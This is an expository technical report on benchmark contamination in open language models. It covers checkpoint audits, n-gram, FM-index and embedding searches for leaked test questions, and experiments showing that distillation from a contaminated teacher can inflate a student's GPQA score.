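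An auditor can use filter code and removal logs to check what developers tried to keep out of the training data. The K2-Horizon team searched its data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results, so anyone testing K2-Horizon on one of the others should check for matches first. The team logged every removal. By its main count, it removed 88,625 documents, and MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, accounted for 85% of the matches. Removal from two datasets was unfinished when the team collected its figures, so an auditor should also confirm that the models were trained on the cleaned files.

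Public filter code also lets other teams look for weaknesses in the filter. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-centred model family, reused some of K2-Horizon's data and screened it with the same search tool. It calculated that the tool's default setting could miss 7.61% of the entries in its own index of test items, and chose a more thorough setting that left none at risk of being missed. K2-Horizon's search may have missed a different share, because it used different settings and benchmarks.

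With the evaluation code, an auditor can check whether the developers ran a test properly. Droste and colleagues first scored Soofi S at 9.8% on Minerva-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Their program had cut off each answer at the first blank line or after 1,024 tokens, often before the model reached a result. After they fixed this, the score was 79.4%. The Soofi team caught the error itself, but when the code is public, outsiders can find such errors too. This one changed the score by far more than most contamination does, so an auditor should rule out such faults before attributing a surprising score to leaked data.

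### A checkpoint audit

Checkpoints show whether a model's answers changed after it saw a test item. Suppose that an auditor finds 100 questions from a benchmark in chunk 200 of a model like Amber. The auditor also selects 100 questions from the same benchmark that do not appear anywhere in the corpus. These match the leaked questions in subject, format and accuracy at earlier checkpoints. The auditor then tests both groups on the checkpoints saved just before and just after chunk 200, with these hypothetical results:

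| Questions | Before chunk 200 | After chunk 200 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In chunk 200 | 30% | 41% | +11 points |
| Matched, absent from the corpus | 30% | 32% | +2 points |

The estimated effect of the leak is the difference between the two changes:

(41 − 30) − (32 − 30) = 9 points

Subtracting the change in the matched group removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as general learning from the rest of the chunk and shared noise between checkpoints. That noise can be large. At one checkpoint of the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by about 28 points, with no corresponding spike in training loss, and recovered by the next evaluation. An auditor without a comparison group could easily mistake such a recovery for the effect of a leak.

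Even so, 9 points is weak evidence with groups this small. Suppose that 17 leaked questions changed from wrong to right and 6 from right to wrong, and that the corresponding counts in the matched group were 8 and 6. The standard error is then about 6 points, so chance could plausibly explain the result. With 400 questions in each group and the same rates of change, the standard error would be about 3 points, and the evidence would be fairly strong.

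An auditor often has only one or a few leaked questions, so whether the model answers them correctly provides very little information. It is better to measure the probability that each checkpoint assigns to the correct answer, which can rise even if the model's chosen answer stays the same. The auditor can also combine questions from different chunks of training data by comparing, for each question, the checkpoints just before and just after the model trained on the chunk containing it.

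The auditor also needs to check the matching, and can do so by repeating the calculation around an earlier chunk that contains none of the leaked questions. The estimated effect there should be close to zero. If the leaked group was already improving faster, the 9 points may reflect a difference between the two groups of questions.

The immediate effect may also differ from the effect on the final model. To study memorisation in Amber, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 passages from each chunk, gave selected checkpoints the first 32 tokens of each passage, and measured how many of the next 32 the model reproduced. Checkpoints reproduced text from the most recent data much better than older text. For each chunk, memorisation dropped slightly with further training and then rose. Copies of the same text in later chunks may explain part of the rise, because the team had combined its source datasets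 without further cleaning. The auditor therefore also needs to compare the two groups at the final checkpoint to estimate how much a leak inflated the published score.

Repeated questions complicate both comparisons. If a copy also appeared in chunk 50, the model may have learned the answer before chunk 200, which makes the immediate effect look too small. If more copies appeared later, the final gap reflects the combined effect of all the copies. Removing duplicate documents helps only partly, since two different web pages can quote the same question. The K2-V2 team also deliberately repeated documents that had many duplicates in the original crawls, because it considered heavy duplication a sign of quality. If the corpus contains paraphrases of the supposedly absent questions, the model improves on those questions too, and the estimated effect shrinks.

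The distance between checkpoints limits how precisely an auditor can locate an effect in training. Amber has a checkpoint for every 3.5 billion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model has 70 public checkpoints and was trained on 22 trillion tokens in pretraining alone, so its checkpoints are more than 300 billion tokens apart on average. The model learns a lot else in that interval, which makes the effect of a few benchmark questions harder to detect.

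Soofi S would be particularly difficult to audit because its team spread the leaked questions evenly through annealing, so there is no single point at which to compare the model before and after exposure. The leak also included all of GPQA, so no unleaked questions from that benchmark remain for a matched group. An auditor would have to write new questions of similar difficulty.

Repeating part of the training is a more reliable check. Starting from the checkpoint before chunk 200, the auditor trains one copy of the model on the original chunk and another on the same chunk without the leaked questions. Both copies can then take the same test, so the auditor doesn't need matched questions. At Amber's reported training speed on 224 graphics processors, one chunk takes about 100 minutes, so the two runs would use about 750 processor-hours. This is expensive for a volunteer but feasible for a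 research group. Several pairs of runs would be better, since small random differences can also change a score.

Amber's developers accidentally did not save the optimizer states, which are the running averages that the training algorithm uses to adjust each weight. They disclose this in their paper, although its comparison table lists Amber's optimizer states as published. Without these states, an auditor cannot exactly continue the original run, but can still make a fair comparison by starting both copies in the same way.

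### How other open projects compare

Olmo 3 also has public training data, code and checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues list the sources in its mid-training mix and describe a new decontamination method for that stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of post-training, used Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after several post-training stages, which could be downloaded without requesting access. It records the hash of each download, which identifies its exact version. Auditors should do the same, because a developer can change the files behind a model's name. Checkpoints from each stage also help to locate a leak. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data includes ZebraLogic puzzles, for example, so an auditor would compare the model before and after reinforcement learning.

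The Swiss AI Initiative released its first Apertus models with data-preparation recipes, evaluation suites and other training records (*Apertus*, 2025). For the next version, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) adds a public list of every training dataset, giving each one's version and licence.

Nvidia has published many of the datasets for its Nemotron models, which the Soofi team used for much of its own corpus. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also gives the settings Nvidia used to remove test questions from its fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data. A program first searches the data for questions similar in wording or meaning to the test questions, and then a language model selects which ones to remove.

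| Project | Records published or promised | Main difficulty for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | Checkpoints from every stage, pretraining data that the team built, logs and code | Data for the later stages have to be regenerated |
| Olmo 3 | Training data, code and checkpoints | Cleaning the mid-training data did not keep test items out of reinforcement learning |
| Apertus 1.5 | Code, post-training checkpoints and a list of all datasets with versions | Rebuilding the pretraining mixture from the listed datasets |
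| Nemotron | Many training datasets and detailed decontamination settings | The final decision to remove a question comes from a closed model, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Soofi S | Selected checkpoints, token counts for each source, and code | One licensed corpus is not public |

### Costs, objections and gaps

Developers may be unable to publish a full training corpus because some of the text belongs to others. The Soofi team licensed 193 million articles from German newspapers and trade journals that it could not republish. These made up 1.3% of the data for the first training phase, and the team estimates that outsiders can rebuild about 99% of its mixture. The team says its release meets the Open Source Initiative's definition but not stricter European proposals, which require every training token to be redistributable.

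That percentage is not very informative about contamination. QA-base made up far less than 1% of Soofi S's annealing data, yet it contained a whole benchmark. The missing newspaper articles are probably a small risk for GPQA because newspapers rarely print graduate-level science questions with their answers. The same 1% would be a serious problem if it were a collection of exam questions.

The K2-Horizon team partly avoids the problem of redistribution by naming the public datasets it used instead of republishing them. It had about 9.4 trillion tokens of such data available, covering English web text, code, mathematics and instructions. This approach saves storage and respects the original licences, but outsiders can rebuild the dataset only while the same versions stay available. For example, the Soofi team's annealing data included a pre-release version of HPLT-4, a web corpus, so someone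 who downloads the final version may get different documents. A list of exact versions, like the one for Apertus 1.5, reduces this risk.

A recipe is an even weaker substitute for the data when language models generate that data. K2-Horizon's mid-training and post-training data contain about 1.17 trillion tokens, and for the part it produced itself, the team released the code instead of the data. Language models usually answer the same prompt differently each time, and some of the pipelines also search the live web, so rerunning the code would show what kind of data the models trained on but not whether it included a particular test question. K2-V2, the older model, is easier to audit in this respect because its developers published their mid-training and fine-tuning datasets.

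Releases can also be incomplete at launch. The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) appeared on 3 September, the day K2-Horizon came out. A day later, Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, tried the links to the pretraining and mid-training datasets and was denied access. The largest model's description listed its intermediate checkpoints, data and training code as coming later. By November the team had published pretraining data and checkpoints for all six models, but for mid-training it offered code to regenerate the data. Anyone relying on a model's openness should first try to download the files.

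Checkpoints take up a lot of storage, but the amount is manageable. The final weights are 758 gigabytes for the largest K2-Horizon model and 2.2 gigabytes for the smallest. If the largest model's 68 public checkpoints are each as large as its final weights, they need about 52 terabytes, more than twice as much as the published training data for the whole family. The developer has to host all of this, but an auditor investigating one leak may need only two or three checkpoints.

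Competition is probably the strongest reason companies keep their data secret. Soofi S uses the architecture of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and a large amount of Nvidia's data. In the Soofi team's tests, it scored 0.6 points higher than the Nvidia model on the English average and 4.6 points higher on the German average. Nvidia may still benefit, since it sells the chips that such projects use. A company that makes its money selling access to a model would gain less from helping a competitor this way.

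Liu and colleagues reply that secrecy forces every team to rediscover the same details and wastes computing power. This is a good reason for universities and public funders to support open projects, but it gives a company with a valuable data recipe little incentive to share it. Openness can also damage a developer's reputation by revealing its mistakes. A closed developer that made the Soofi team's mistake could have kept its GPQA score without anyone noticing.

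## Searching open training data for test questions

One search method found 0.4% of the programming tasks in MBPP in DCLM, the web corpus behind OLMo 2, while another found an equivalent of every MBPP task in Olmo 3's training data. The corpora differ, but the results differ mainly because the methods define a match differently. An auditor can search for the same run of words, the same string of characters or the same meaning, and each search misses some leaked questions and flags some text that doesn't contain any.

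### Shared runs of words

The usual search looks for n-gram overlap, in four steps:

1. The program puts the test questions and the training text into a common form. For *MixtureVitae* (2025), a pretraining dataset, this included converting text to lower case and dropping very common words.
2. It cuts each test question into overlapping runs of n words or tokens, and builds a lookup table that shows which questions contain each run.
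3. It takes runs from each training document and looks them up in the table.
4. When it finds a match, it measures how much of the question the document shares. Developers then delete the documents that score above a threshold.

Suppose a test question is "How many moons does Mars have and what are they called?" and a web page says "Our quiz asked how many moons does Mars have and what names they go by." The two share a run of eight words, from "how" to "what". The question has 11 words, so it contains 11 − 5 + 1 = 7 five-word runs, and four of them appear on the page.

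| Length of run | Runs in the question | Runs also on the page | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 8 words | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 13 words | 0 | 0 | No match possible |

The 13-word search would miss even an exact copy of the question, because the question has fewer than 13 words. None of the three searches would find a page that asks for the names of the red planet's two satellites.

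A run length of 13 is still a common choice. Singh and colleagues compared runs of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens and found that, on almost every benchmark, searches for the longer runs missed items on which the models had an advantage. Searches for shorter runs find more of these items but also produce more accidental matches.

The scoring in decon, the Allen Institute's search tool, is meant to limit accidental matches. The *K2-Horizon* team set the tool to look for shared runs of eight tokens. It extends each match token by token and scores the overlap, giving rare runs more weight and requiring a closer match for short questions. The team removed every document that scored at least 0.85. About 172,000 of the 197,149 matches scored 0.95 or higher, so most were near-exact copies. This kind of search would find little else, so the result does not show whether most leaks are copies. The team acknowledges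 that the search cannot find paraphrased or translated questions, such as those in Soofi S's data.

Some matches are false positives. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) gives examples of stock phrases from multiple-choice exams, such as "a true true b false false", that Microsoft's developers tried not to count as leaks. Short pieces of code can also produce false matches. In a case study for *CIDR* (2026), a dataset of industrial source code, researchers removed 907 files that shared 13 tokens with a benchmark solution. Of these, 380 matched the solution to the same task, a generic way to split a list in PHP. Developers working on *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), a synthetic science corpus, inspected 190 apparent matches with the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD and found all of them false.

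Rules that prevent false matches can also hide real ones. In an experiment for *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a corpus of machine-translated text, developers removed a document only if its matching run of text occurred fewer than ten times in the corpus. This keeps documents that match only on stock phrases, but it would also keep copies of a test question that appeared on ten websites. The MixtureVitae developers deleted from their lookup table every run that also occurs in a benchmark's train split. This lets them use train splits freely, but makes it harder to find test questions that closely repeat training questions.

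Another option is to check each match more closely. *L20-Edu-135M* (Li, 2026) first looked for shared runs of 13 tokens, then measured the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. This second test removed 23 examples from a small model's training data. Li calls the result "not a proof of zero contamination". The method misses paraphrases that share no 13-token run with a test question, because the second test is applied only to matches from the first.

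Searches can also fail because of software faults. Ettinger and colleagues report that the first version of decon did not work on SQuAD v2 because of a preprocessing fault. It also mishandled DROP, a benchmark of short questions about long passages. A faulty search can report no contamination even when the data contains test questions, so developers should plant a few test questions and confirm that the search finds them.

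### Character strings in an indexed corpus

An n-gram scan has to go through the whole corpus again for each new benchmark. *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead indexes the corpus once, and anyone can then count how often a string occurs in it, usually within seconds.

The index relies on sorting. The word "banana" has six endings, which in alphabetical order are *a*, *ana*, *anana*, *banana*, *na* and *nana*. Wherever a string occurs in the word, one of these endings begins with it, and sorting puts all such endings next to each other. To count "ana", the program works backwards from its last letter:

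- Three endings begin with *a*.
- Two of them have an *n* just before them in the word, so two endings begin with *na*.
- Both of those have an *a* before them, so "ana" occurs twice.

Search time depends on the length of the search string and hardly at all on the length of the text. Storing the position of every ending would take several times as much space as the text itself. Infini-gram mini uses an FM-index, which stores only one position in 32, along with a compressed list of the letters that come before the sorted endings. It works out the other positions during a search. The index is 44% of the size of the text, and Xu and colleagues indexed 45.6 terabytes in about 50 days on one server.

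To check a test question, they take a 50-character string starting at each word, for as long as 50 characters remain, and look up each string in the corpus. If *m* of the question's *S* strings occur at least once, the overlap is

η = *m*/*S*

They call a question clean if η is below 20%, suspicious if it is at least 20% but below 80%, and dirty if it is 80% or more. For example, a question with 25 strings is dirty if at least 20 of them occur in the corpus. The table shows the share of dirty questions in samples of 1,000 from each benchmark. ARC is a set of school science questions with an easy and a hard version. The Pile contains text up to 2020 and DCLM text up to 2022.

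| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM | Web crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.9% | 16.2% | 7.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% |
| ARC-Easy | 1.5% | 32.3% | 5.4% |

The MMLU figure for DCLM is close to the 24% that Godey and colleagues found in OLMo 2's data with a different search. DCLM has higher rates than the newer crawl, probably because it is larger and draws on about ten years of crawls. Its builders also kept only the pages their quality filter ranked highly, and that filter ranked exam questions near the top in the Gaperon experiment.

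Some of these questions were on the web before the benchmark existed. MMLU-Pro came out in 2024, after the Pile, so its questions in the Pile must come from older sources that MMLU-Pro also used, directly or through MMLU. A model can learn the answers from those sources too, so keeping a benchmark's own files private is not enough to prevent contamination.

Rates also vary between crawls. Xu and colleagues found that 2.7% of the sampled SQuAD passages were dirty in the January 2025 crawl and 33.0% in the next one they tested.

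The search requires every character to match, including capitals. If a website changes one word in the middle of a question, every 50-character string that includes the word fails to match. About nine strings would fail, enough to lower the match rate of a 25-string question from 100% to 64% and change its label from "dirty" to "suspicious". False matches mostly involve very short questions. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" is a question in a commonsense benchmark, but it also appears on a web page among unrelated lines of dialogue.

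### Why a match does not prove that a score is inflated

A copied question helps a model most if the answer appears with it. Xu and colleagues used a language model to check for the answer in a passage around each match. In DCLM, 82.6% of the dirty questions appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% appeared without the answer. In the January 2025 crawl, these figures were 58.0% and 30.2%. The passage included only 400 characters on either side of the match, so the check would have missed answers further down the page.

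In that crawl, most of the matches with the mathematics benchmark GSM8K came from a dataset for testing whether models can spot errors. The dataset contains GSM8K questions with deliberately wrong solutions, so a model that memorised those solutions could do worse on the benchmark.

Even a large overlap between training data and a benchmark may raise scores only a little. *Lost in Inference* (2024) examines benchmarks that test whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. Researchers trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, searched the training data for runs of eight tokens that also appear in the benchmarks, and compared scores on the full benchmarks with scores on the unmatched items. Large parts of three benchmarks had matches, but the matches had virtually no effect on the scores. Almost every item in a fourth benchmark had a match, which left too few clean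 items for a reliable comparison. *IronLLM* (2026), which presents a family of compact models, likewise found only small differences on most benchmarks after removing the contaminated items.

Further training can also erase the effects of a leak. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found in experiments that repeating an entire benchmark 12 times in the training data had no effect on the model's score on that benchmark after enough further training. Part of the explanation is weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights slightly at every training step and so limits how long an early example can influence them.

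Test questions that leak into training late are therefore more worrying than those that leak in early, which is why Ettinger and colleagues concentrated their search on mid-training data. Copies of the ZebraLogic puzzles entered Olmo 3's training even later, during reinforcement learning.

### Finding the same problem in different words

Researchers find paraphrases with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

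Spiesberger and colleagues used this method to search for semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data. They embedded a 1% sample of the pretraining and mid-training data and all the post-training data for the Instruct version, about 260 gigabytes altogether. This took two days on eight graphics processors. Embedding all of the pretraining data at the same speed would take more than six months.

The researchers searched five training datasets for tasks from MBPP and from CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems. For each task, they selected 100 candidates from each dataset, all from the 0.1% of texts most similar to the task. Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro checked the candidates that Flash had marked as duplicates.

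A judge is necessary because similar texts often pose different problems. Fewer than 1% of the candidates with a cosine similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60–85% of those above 0.8. *Optimsyn* (2026), a method for generating synthetic data, includes a search that removes everything above a similarity threshold. This deletes some harmless text on the same topic and keeps any duplicate that scores below the threshold.

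Spiesberger and colleagues tested Flash on 190 pairs that they had labelled by hand:

- It recognised at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task.
- When the test task was a special case of the training task, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs.
- It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

The search found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP task and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. The team calls these figures lower bounds because the judge misses more duplicates than it wrongly flags and because they did not search most of the pretraining data.

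A test item counts as duplicated if even one of its candidates passes, which weakens that argument. A judge that wrongly accepts 5% of non-duplicates would accept about five out of 100 candidates, so almost every item would appear to have a duplicate even if none did. This is not a serious problem for MBPP, where about 40% of the candidates were duplicates, far more than the errors could explain. Duplicates of CodeForces problems are much rarer, so the 75.9% figure is more sensitive to mistakes. In the hand-labelled sample, however, Flash's only false alarms on CodeForces involved training problems that solved part of the test problem, and the check by Gemini 3 Pro should have removed some of those.

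In 63% of the duplicate pairs from CodeForces and 43% of those from MBPP, the two problems had different statements but the same algorithm solved both. One MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the two problems are the same.

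Other MBPP tasks are so basic that programmers write them all the time. One asks for the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a short C function for the same calculation, which gives the wrong answer because C rounds 4/3 down to 1. An earlier draft, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), notes that people can invent such duplicates independently. The MBPP result is therefore good evidence that the test contains familiar exercises, but it does not show that anyone was careless with the test set.

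Before the Olmo team fixed the error, its reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set, including 70% or more of the larger puzzles. An n-gram search of that data could have found the copies, so the problem was where the team searched, not the method it used.

It is less clear how much the copies raised the score. Olmo 3 scored 18% on ZebraLogic after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4% after training on preference pairs and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the last rise of 4.5 points mainly to the copies. But the score had risen by 10.4 points during preference training, which had no copies in its data, so general improvement could explain the last rise too. Separate scores for the copied and uncopied puzzles would help settle this.

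The team also ran several published decontamination methods on the confirmed duplicates from CodeForces and MBPP.

| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match, as for GPT-4 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 13-gram overlap, as for GPT-3 | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's method | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's method | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

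The Olmo team had already cleaned its mid-training data, which may have removed some of the easiest matches and lowered these percentages. Even so, the methods miss most duplicates of this kind. Removing every MBPP duplicate would be hard to justify, since a developer would have to delete a large amount of ordinary beginners' code. Filtering is more realistic for harder benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues trained an open model on the judge's labels, and it found 84% of the CodeForces duplicates in a validation set, with few false alarms.

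### How much the duplicates raise scores

The next question is whether duplicates can raise a score at realistic rates. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated a natural rate from MBPP. About 40% of the 0.1% of texts most similar to a given task were duplicates of it, which gives 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples.

They then trained models on duplicates of MuSR, the benchmark of short mystery stories, which has no known duplicates in Olmo 3's data. The clean training set had 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. For the contaminated set, they replaced 500 of these with four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR stories. They kept the other 125 stories for testing. The table shows accuracy on these held-out stories after ten passes through the training data.

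| Model | Before training | Clean data | Data with duplicates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 points |

All three differences are statistically significant, but the Olmo result partly reflects a decline in the clean model. Halfway through training, the clean model scored 57.4% and the contaminated one 56.5%. The clean model then lost 6.4 points. The contaminated model's final score is only 5 points above the clean model's halfway score. The clean Qwen models kept improving, so their results are better evidence that the duplicates helped. The significance tests compare answers across questions and do not measure how much the results would vary if the team repeated the training.

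The "natural" rate is also debatable. MBPP consists of very common exercises, so harder benchmarks probably have far fewer duplicates. If each of MBPP's 257 test tasks had duplicates in 4 of every 10,000 training examples, about a tenth of all training examples would be MBPP duplicates, unless many matched several tasks at once. That share is conceivable for fine-tuning data full of short coding exercises, but hard to believe for web text. The experiment shows what can happen to a heavily duplicated benchmark, and its 10 to 11 points should not be subtracted from benchmark scores in general.

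It is also uncertain whether the models learned anything beyond MuSR. The control was again the set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scores near chance (28%, against about 24% for guessing). Qwen3 did improve modestly on the puzzles after training on the duplicates, which suggests some of its gain carried over.

The team's other fine-tuning experiments gave mixed results. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles barely improved its accuracy on that benchmark, and one version lowered it by more than 8 points. Rewritten MBPP solutions raised accuracy by 8.7 points on the tasks they came from and by 7.2 points on held-out tasks. They also raised the score on HumanEval, the control benchmark for programming, from 55.3% to 67.0%. If that gain is real, the model learned some programming from the duplicates that was useful beyond MBPP.

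As a further check, the team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate training texts most similar to each benchmark and found no substantial gains. This suggests that the duplicates themselves matter, not just their topic. The check is weak for MuSR because even the most similar texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting, alongside each main benchmark, a control benchmark from the same field on which the model scores well above chance. They also warn against reading their work as debunking language models. In their view, duplicates make it unclear how much of a benchmark gain reflects broader ability, but do not make the gain illusory.

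### Why open projects look worse

Researchers could make these discoveries only because they had the training data. Outsiders cannot run the same searches on a closed developer's data, so they find no duplicates there. A reader who only counts published cases will conclude that open models are more contaminated, even if closed models are just as contaminated or worse.

Spiesberger and colleagues found the duplicates in Olmo 3 only because its developers were unusually transparent. They say it would be unfair to assume that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, and that this assumption would create "a perverse incentive against transparency". A developer that expects criticism for every leak outsiders find has a reason to withhold its data, which would prevent outsiders from finding or reporting the leaks.

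The team suspects that closed models' training data contain more duplicates, because those datasets are larger and developers increasingly rephrase text on purpose. This is plausible but untested, and closed developers may filter their data more thoroughly than their public descriptions suggest.

The same bias affects comparisons between open projects. The QVAC Genesis III developers found 17 contaminated documents among 159.6 million by searching for overlapping wording. An embedding search of the same corpus might find many more. Olmo 3 looks worse partly because researchers have searched its data much more thoroughly.

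Publishing the results of a clean-up can have a similar effect. The K2-Horizon team's 197,149 matches record text it removed, but a critic could easily quote the number as evidence of contamination. Critics have no such number to quote against a developer that never searched or never published its results.

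## How a contaminated teacher model raises a student's scores

Many developers now train models partly on the output of other models. If one of those models has memorised a benchmark, some of that knowledge may reach the new model through data that contain no test questions, so searching the data for test questions would not reveal it. In the clearest demonstration, a tiny model's score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 26% to 74% after training on medical exam questions. The conditions were extreme, and experiments closer to ordinary practice have found smaller and less certain effects.

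### Two ways to learn from a teacher

In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher, which is usually larger. The student can learn from two kinds of material:

- **Generated text:** the teacher writes answers, and the student trains on them like any other text. This is the usual method when the teacher is a closed model, because it needs nothing but the answers.
- **Output probabilities:** the student tries to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible answer or next token. Researchers call these probabilities soft labels.

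Soft labels contain more information per example than a single answer. Suppose a teacher gives the four options of an exam question probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. If it outputs only "A", the student's training data won't show that the teacher gave B twice the probability of C.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) showed in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* how much a student can learn from a teacher's probabilities about things it has never seen. They trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a smaller one to match its probabilities on images that included no 3s. The smaller network still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. It chose "3" too rarely, and when they increased its bias towards that answer, it recognised 996. They used the test set to choose the size of the increase, so the second figure slightly overstates the student's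 accuracy. The teacher had presumably given images of other digits a higher probability of being a 3 when they looked a little like one, which was enough for the student to learn the shape.

A developer whose dataset includes correct answers can train on those and on the teacher's soft labels together. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, used this loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

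L = (1 − α)·L_hard + α·L_soft

L_hard measures the student's error against the dataset's correct answers. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives to the correct answer, so it falls to zero as that probability approaches 1. L_soft measures how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's. The researchers tried two versions: the squared difference between the models' raw scores, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the teacher's influence.

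With the KL version and unscaled probabilities, the combined loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are a weighted average of the correct label and the teacher's probabilities. If A is correct in the example above and α is 0.6, the student's target for A is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.70.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
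| Student's target at α = 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The labels come from the dataset, so anything the teacher has memorised elsewhere can reach the student only through L_soft. Setting α = 0 removes the teacher's influence, which gives researchers a control.

### A high GPQA score from unrelated exam questions

Mansurov and colleagues first fine-tuned several teachers on the test questions and answers of GPQA-Diamond, until the teachers scored between 93% and 100% on it. Each teacher then taught a student using questions from either MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, or RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exam questions. The students never trained on a GPQA question.

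The smallest student was a two-layer version of BERT, an early Google language model that normally has 12 layers. After ordinary training on the exam questions, it scored 25.8% on GPQA-Diamond, about the same as guessing among four options. After training on MedMCQA with a contaminated teacher, it averaged 73.9% over three runs. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 77.3%. The same inflation could easily pass for progress in a larger model, where a high score on graduate-level science questions would be more plausible.

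The researchers also varied α, with one run per setting:

| α | BERT, squared difference | BERT, KL divergence | GPT-2, squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.8% | 25.8% | 26.8% |
| 0.1 | 48.5% | 32.3% | 30.8% |
| 0.5 | 68.2% | 56.6% | 41.4% |
| 1.0 | 74.7% | 71.7% | 39.9% |

The row for α = 0 shows that the medical questions alone taught BERT nothing useful for GPQA. Giving the teacher a weight of just 0.1 nearly doubled BERT's score when the loss used squared differences. The other two results at 0.1 are much less clear. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score near 26% has a standard error of

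√(0.26 × 0.74 / 198) ≈ 0.031

or about 3 percentage points. GPT-2's gain of 4 points at α = 0.1 could easily be chance.

The effect also survived five generations of distillation, in which each student became the teacher of a fresh student. With α = 1, BERT's scores were 74.7%, 73.2%, 73.2%, 70.7% and 72.2%. With α = 0.6, they fell from 70.7% to 54.0%, presumably because each generation also learned from the medical dataset's own labels, which pulled it away from the teacher. A team may therefore need to know about more than its immediate teacher, because a model four steps back could have trained on the test even if nobody since then has seen a test question.

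Students needed little data. With α = 1, BERT scored 49.0% after training on 500 medical questions, 65.2% after 5,000 and 70.2% after 15,000. More data brought only small gains.

The medical questions did not even have to make sense. The researchers damaged MedMCQA in four ways and trained BERT on each version with α = 1:

| Change to the medical questions | GPQA-Diamond score |
|---|---|
| None | 74.7% |
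| Random characters as answer options | 56.6% |
| Identical answer options | 50.0% |
| Random characters as both questions and options | 49.0% |
| The same repeated letter in every question and option | 28.7% |

Mansurov and colleagues count the last result as above random, but it is only about one standard error above 25%, and we would expect such a result if no knowledge passed from teacher to student. When every example is identical, the teacher gives the same probabilities each time, so the student can learn almost nothing about how the teacher responds to other inputs.

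The other rows suggest an explanation. Training on GPQA changes the teacher's weights, which affect its response to any text, including gibberish. A student that copies enough of these responses learns to respond nearly as the teacher would to other text too, including GPQA questions. If this is right, the content of the medical questions matters mainly because varied, realistic text reveals more about how the teacher responds.

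### Weaker effects in larger models

The results for Meta's Llama models are a better guide to current practice, and they are much weaker. The table shows GPQA-Diamond scores for students with contaminated teachers.

| Student | Teacher | Trained on MedMCQA | Trained on RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2 layers | BERT, 2 layers | 73.9% | 69.2% |
| BERT, 2 layers | BERT, 12 layers | 59.4% | 46.4% |
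| BERT, 12 layers | BERT, 12 layers | 69.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | GPT-2, 12 layers | 50.3% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | 39.4% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | 35.9% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 30.4% |

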